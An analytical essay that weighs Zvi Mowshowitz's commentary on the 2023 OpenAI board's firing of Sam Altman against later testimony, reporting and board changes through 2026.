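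Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended Altman in 2025, writing that history would judge him "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Mowshowitz quoted the comment and disagreed with it. Achiam had earlier said that the board's complaints did not justify firing Altman, though he thought the decision was not so unreasonable. Someone could accept that most of the incidents happened and still fairly hold that position. The evidence that Altman often misled people is now strong, but it is a matter of judgement whether this required removing him without warning and before anyone had checked the memo's claims.

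### Why honesty was also a safety question

The directors' brief discussion of a merger with Anthropic is weak evidence that they fired Altman over safety. The merger, which they discussed the weekend after the firing, would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner has disputed his account. Even if Sutskever is right, the discussion mainly shows whom the directors might have trusted to run OpenAI after Altman had gone.

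A better argument comes from Sutskever's memo, in which, according to The New Yorker, he concluded that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Marantz said that Sutskever had come to feel Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button". For Sutskever, then, dishonesty mattered so much because of what OpenAI was trying to build. The directors also depended unusually heavily on Altman's word. Toner said he was their main source of information about the company, so they couldn't oversee its safety work if they didn't believe him.

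Mowshowitz's phrase "ordinary business issues" is wrong here because some of the alleged falsehoods were about the safety of a powerful technology, which these directors were supposed to judge. The conduct itself was ordinary enough, and directors of a furniture company might also have fired a chief executive for it.

### Mowshowitz's list of likely grounds

Mowshowitz did less well at naming the board's specific grounds for firing Altman. In *The Battle of the Board* he suggested Altman's fundraising for a chip company, his plans for an AI device company, OpenAI's lobbying against parts of the EU's AI Act, its price cuts, and its offer to protect customers from copyright claims.

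Some evidence supports the chip company as a reason for the firing. In December 2023 the New York Times reported on Altman's dealings with the board over the project, and Mowshowitz took this as confirmation that Altman had not been "consistently candid" about it. Mowshowitz conceded that silence might not have broken any rule if Altman answered honestly when asked. Toner did not include the project among her examples in 2024. On lobbying, the New Yorker later described Altman calling for regulation in public while OpenAI quietly opposed it, but as part of a wider portrait, not as a reason for the firing. The device company, the price cuts and the copyright offer do not appear in Toner's examples or in the main findings Mowshowitz took from Hagey.

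Mowshowitz came closer when he guessed in passing that Altman had expanded OpenAI's products at its developer conference "in the face of safety concerns". OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo there on 6 November 2023, and the known complaint does involve that launch, though it is about what Altman said the lawyers had decided rather than danger from the model. Mowshowitz also mentioned the departures that led to Anthropic, and Sutskever brought up the quarrel with Amodei in his memo.

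Almost everything on the list was public knowledge in November 2023, but the directors' complaints were mostly about things only insiders had seen. Altman had recently spoken of being in the room for a new discovery, and people speculated that OpenAI had made a secret breakthrough, possibly with a system called Gobi, that had frightened the board. Mowshowitz was right to treat this as speculation. "What did Ilya see?" remained a popular question in Silicon Valley for years, but Farrow and Marantz found no such single explanation in the memo.

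Mowshowitz missed Murati's role. He could hardly have guessed it in November, when she was replying to Altman with hearts and her name came first on the employees' letter. But in December he had the Washington Post's report that senior leaders had complained to the board. He found it concerning that they had felt the need to, but wrote that the details "sound like ordinary things that happen at a company", and did not ask who the leaders were.

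## Why the firing failed, and what Mowshowitz expected next

The directors had enough votes to fire Altman, but not enough support to run OpenAI without him. They refused to explain themselves to the staff, and by Monday both Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied much of the board's evidence, had signed the letter telling the board to resign. Mowshowitz saw on 22 November 2023 that the silence had done great damage, though he missed one of the main reasons for it. He also hoped the next board would restrain Altman, but gave up most of that hope within four months.

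### The board's silence

In *The Battle of the Board*, Mowshowitz suggested two reasons for the directors' silence besides the fear that a list of small examples would look weak. Giving details might expose them to legal trouble, and might also make reconciling with Altman harder. The New York Times gave the legal guess some support in December, when it reported that the directors had accused Altman of lying but said they couldn't elaborate for legal reasons.

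Hagey's 2025 article, as Mowshowitz summarized it, gave a reason for the directors' silence that he had not thought of, which was largely to protect Murati as a source. That would explain why they told the staff so little, but not why they withheld the case against Altman from Murati, who had supplied much of it. By Hagey's account, they asked her to become interim chief executive without saying why they had fired him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that she pressed them for a fuller justification.

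Toner's explanation mostly covers the days before the vote. She said in 2024 that the directors told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman for the same reason. This was a good reason to surprise Altman, but it no longer applied once he knew. After that, the staff heard mostly from his side.

The directors also seem not to have expected a revolt. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, they "did not anticipate" that firing Altman would destabilise the company. This is compatible with Toner's account, since they could have feared he would block the vote and still assumed he would leave quietly afterwards. In *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (2024), Mowshowitz called this misjudgment a massive error. He argued that Altman was known to relish such fights and had no shares to lose if OpenAI collapsed,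 while the company depended on its staff and its Microsoft partnership and could lose both if he left.

### Murati and Sutskever change sides

Murati denies that she changed sides. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that she had taken her concerns about Altman to directors the previous October. She told her team that she had never approached the board, had only answered when individual directors asked her, and had "fought their actions aggressively". At the trial she was much more critical of Altman. Khaleej Times reported her saying that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, but that she had still wanted him to remain chief executive.

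That position is coherent, but Sutskever's testimony that the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" makes it harder to fully accept. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, relays Toner's testimony that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that she was the one deciding it. Murati's explanation is that OpenAI was about to fall apart. She told an interviewer in June 2026 that it would have "imploded" without her involvement, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. Toner and Murati agree that Murati's choice mattered enormously.

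Sutskever's change of side is easier to explain, and Mowshowitz explained it correctly at the time. He wrote on 22 November that Sutskever had reversed course once the situation threatened to tear OpenAI apart. At the trial, Sutskever said he had supported Altman's return because otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and, according to Reuters, did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in OpenAI's staff. He apologized publicly about five hours after Nadella announced that Altman was joining Microsoft.

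Money is another possible motive. By May 2026, Sutskever valued his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, though it was presumably worth much less in 2023. He said in his deposition that on the Saturday after the firing he had not been worried about losing it. Nobody can check that, but his stated reason fits the timing well enough without a financial motive.

After the deposition became public, Mowshowitz wrote that Sutskever and Murati had "lost their nerve and folded", and that Murati's refusal to support the board was fatal. He thought the firing would have worked, and Murati could have become the permanent chief executive, if everyone had been open about their reasons from the start and otherwise executed well. In 2023 he had asked whether better explanations could have won over the employees, and answered, "We will never know." That answer was better, because Murati says she didn't want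 Altman removed and, by Mowshowitz's own earlier argument, a list of small complaints might have persuaded nobody.

### Who was willing to destroy OpenAI?

On 22 November 2023, Mowshowitz wrote that both sides were "credibly willing to blow up OpenAI" to keep the other from controlling its board. In March 2025 he wrote that Altman had been willing to burn the company down and the board had not, without mentioning that this reversed his earlier claim.

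The main evidence for the 2023 version is what Toner told OpenAI's executives after the firing. Jason Kwon told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner replied, according to the New York Times, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." Sutskever, who was there, remembered her putting it even more directly.

This is defensible as a statement about OpenAI's charter. Under the charter, OpenAI fulfills its mission if its work helps others build safe AGI, and it commits to stop competing with a safety-minded project that gets close to AGI first. One reader of the December post compared Toner to a fire captain reminding trainees that they may have to enter a burning building. Mowshowitz had defended the idea in November, arguing that OpenAI under Altman's full control might be worse for the mission than no OpenAI. In December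 he still understood the logic but couldn't believe that she had said it aloud.

Toner's remark doesn't show that the directors intended to destroy anything. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no. That December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the goal of firing Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI", and called pressure on her to bring him back an "intimidation tactic" (Fortune, 2023).

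The talk of a merger with Anthropic is even weaker evidence. By Sutskever's account, Toner told the other directors about the proposal, but he didn't know which side had approached the other first. He said the directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. He didn't know what the obstacles were, and said the discussions ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Mowshowitz, who found Toner highly credible, reported that she called this version untrue and said the episode was unrelated to the rest of the crisis.

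Sutskever and Toner's disagreement is hard to settle, because his memory of the call was incomplete and she has reason to play it down. But directors who considered putting Anthropic's leaders in charge were trying to keep OpenAI's work going, even if a merger would have ended the company's independence.

Altman's side made the more concrete threat, in the letter about moving to Microsoft, but employees quoted by Business Insider called the letter "an audacious bluff". They said some colleagues had felt pressured to sign, and that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft because it was so slow and bureaucratic. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares to outside investors, and a former employee guessed that about 70% of the signers mainly wanted that sale to go ahead. Microsoft had made only a verbal promise to match their pay.

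The employee known as Roon remembered a different mood. He described hundreds of people in a backyard learning about the letter, with so many trying to sign at once that the shared document stopped working. He wrote that half the company signed between two and three in the morning, at a time when signing seemed to mean giving up their OpenAI shares. Roon agreed that people would rather have stayed, but he would still have bet on most of the company re-forming at Microsoft.

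Mowshowitz thought the two accounts were more compatible than Roon realised, and he was probably right. They disagree mostly about motives, and people can sign a letter angrily at 2am while also hoping they never have to carry out its threat. The signers also didn't commit to leaving, since they wrote only that they "may" leave.

The directors had already called two such bluffs. Executives had told them to resign that night or lose the whole team, but then stayed. Altman's allies had set another deadline for Sunday, and the board responded by appointing Shear. By Monday, though, the staff had somewhere to go, and Murati and Sutskever had signed the letter. Even employees who disliked Microsoft could have gone to other companies, which would have hurt OpenAI just as much. On the day of Mowshowitz's post, a LessWrong reader argued that Altman had control if he could destroy the organisation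 and the swing director was unwilling to let that happen, and Sutskever's testimony supports this.

### Altman's promise to help

In December 2023 Mowshowitz thought he had found "at least one very clear cut case" of Altman saying something false. The New York Times reported that Altman responded to his firing by asking, "How can I help?" When the directors urged him to support an interim chief executive, he assured them he would. Within hours, the newspaper wrote, he "changed his mind and declared war" on the board. Mowshowitz thought the promise might have mattered a great deal, because directors who expected Altman to cooperate had a reason to keep their complaints private.

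A commenter objected that Altman had promised to support an interim chief executive, not the board. The directors replaced Murati for being too close to Altman, and as far as anyone knew, he was also cordial with Shear.

The objection is clever but a little too generous. According to the New Yorker, Altman flew home on the day of the firing and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The extracts Mowshowitz printed in 2026 describe a "war room" and more than twelve hours of phone calls a day. Altman says he was ready to accept the decision until others persuaded him to fight. If he was campaigning for his old job by that evening, he was hardly supporting his replacement, although Murati, the interim chief executive, also wanted him back.

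Even so, this was a poor example of a lie. Altman broke a promise, but nobody has shown that he intended to break it when he made it. He may have meant his offer to help when he was fired on a video call, then changed his mind once his friends started calling. The Times itself wrote that he changed his mind. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that at the trial he denied having tried to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings". That answer is more plausible here than for most of the complaints against him.

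### How well did Altman play?

On 22 November Mowshowitz wrote that Altman had played the political and communication games "masterfully". He admired how Altman had let several deadlines pass and lost "no credibility". In December, after reading how the directors had called the first bluff, he wrote that such threats become "far less credible" once they fail, and advised negotiators against repeating them. He still called Altman's handling of the press a master class.

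By March 2025, Mowshowitz thought Altman had won "because the opposition played badly, not because he played so well". He warned readers against treating the story mainly as one of board incompetence, since those directors were gone and Altman was still in charge. In November 2025, he described Altman's side blaming effective altruism as "a brilliant response".

These judgements are partly compatible, because Mowshowitz had said from the start that the board "utterly failed" to communicate, and someone can be good with the press and still lose his majority on the board. But the later evidence favours the less admiring judgement of Altman. He had allowed the vote to happen, and his early deadlines did not work. He won after the directors had withheld information from Murati and Sutskever had spent most of the weekend offline.

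### What he expected from the new board

Mowshowitz makes few predictions in the posts that could be judged right or wrong. Mostly he describes the situation and says what he hopes will happen, or warns about what would follow if things went wrong.

| Date | What Mowshowitz wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | Altman "did not get an obviously controlled board" | True at the time; Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 |
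| 22 November 2023 | The fight was "far from over", if the new board took the charter seriously and could grow into a check on Altman | Mowshowitz called it "largely over" in March 2024 |
| December 2023 | He was "bullish on the new board", with D'Angelo and perhaps two neutral arbiters | He called the expanded board "not good news" in March 2024 |
| December 2023 | A board captured by business interests "would be a catastrophe" | Partly borne out, depending on how one judges the 2025 restructuring |
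| December 2023 | Altman having effective control of the board would be "highly worrisome" | Mowshowitz concluded in March 2025 that he did control OpenAI |

Mowshowitz was optimistic early on partly because of Larry Summers, whom he called "a well-known bullet-biter", someone who accepts the unpleasant conclusions of an argument, and "associated with Effective Altruism". A LessWrong reader asked what supported this, and the post gives no evidence. The nearest thing to a link is that Summers chaired the Center for Global Development, a think tank that has received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement. That is a weak reason to expect him to share the movement's worries about AI.

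The WilmerHale review was the new board's first test. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. OpenAI's summary of their findings, which Mowshowitz reprinted, is less favourable to Altman than its reputation suggests. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had caused the firing and that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. It faulted the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had the right to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Mowshowitz oversimplified these findings when he opened his post by saying that the review had found "no wrongdoing anywhere".

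Later evidence gives more support to his doubts about the process. A person WilmerHale had interviewed told the Washington Post that the firm offered no confidential way to share information. Mowshowitz concluded that the investigation "probably was not real". The New Yorker later reported that OpenAI had released no report and that directors had received the findings in oral briefings. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received a briefing, and a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors thought the doubts might require another investigation. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to question the independence of Summers or Bret Taylor but had been too far from the process to judge it.

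OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board together with the review. Three new directors joined him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. Mowshowitz thought they had the gravitas their predecessors lacked, but found no sign that any of them understood the technology or had views on its dangers. He still didn't think Altman fully controlled the board, but expected it to let him run the company as he chose. He asked for a technical expert and an advocate for safety among the later appointments. OpenAI partly did this in August 2024 by adding Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who works on AI safety. In 2025 Simo took a job running OpenAI's applications business, reporting to Altman. Summers resigned from the board that November, after his correspondence with the sex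 offender Jeffrey Epstein was published.

Gwern made much more precise forecasts shortly before the March announcement. He thought it 85% likely that Altman would still be chief executive in June 2024, 60% likely that Altman would join the new board, and 85% likely that the full report would stay unpublished. He also gave Sutskever a 90% chance and Murati a 75% chance of leaving or having a clearly smaller role by the end of the year. All five forecasts came true. Mowshowitz quoted the list, accepted the first estimate and agreed that Altman was back in charge, but gave no numbers of his own.

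Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, as Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, and Murati left that autumn. Fortune (2024) observed that the slogan staff had used to support Altman, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was ageing poorly. OpenAI also dissolved the team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that worked on controlling AI smarter than people. It had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that the team got between 1% and 2%.

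Mowshowitz calls these departures a purge. Many people who worried about AI's dangers did leave, but Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. In 2025, Mowshowitz acknowledged that OpenAI still had many excellent people working on safety and handled its releases more responsibly than many competitors.

The October 2025 restructuring weakened the arrangement that had made the firing possible. OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company, and the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of it. All but one of the foundation's directors, who were meant to put the mission ahead of profit, also sat on the for-profit board. The bylaw change that Shopifreaks reported also made Altman harder to fire.

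Mowshowitz's optimism about the new board proved wrong, and so did "far from over" as a description of the struggle inside OpenAI. Musk kept fighting from outside, and his lawsuit sought to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, but it failed in May 2026. Mowshowitz's warnings deserve more credit. In December 2023, while still hopeful, he named the loss of independent oversight as the danger, and much of what he feared later happened. The warnings were not predictions, though, because he did not say how likely he thought that outcome was.

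Altman used to reassure people by pointing out that the board could fire him. Mowshowitz wrote in March 2025 that this now meant "very little" in practice. In November 2025, he thought Altman would have to behave ten times worse to get into the same trouble again. The directors kept the formal power to remove him, but none is known to have tried to use it since the firing.
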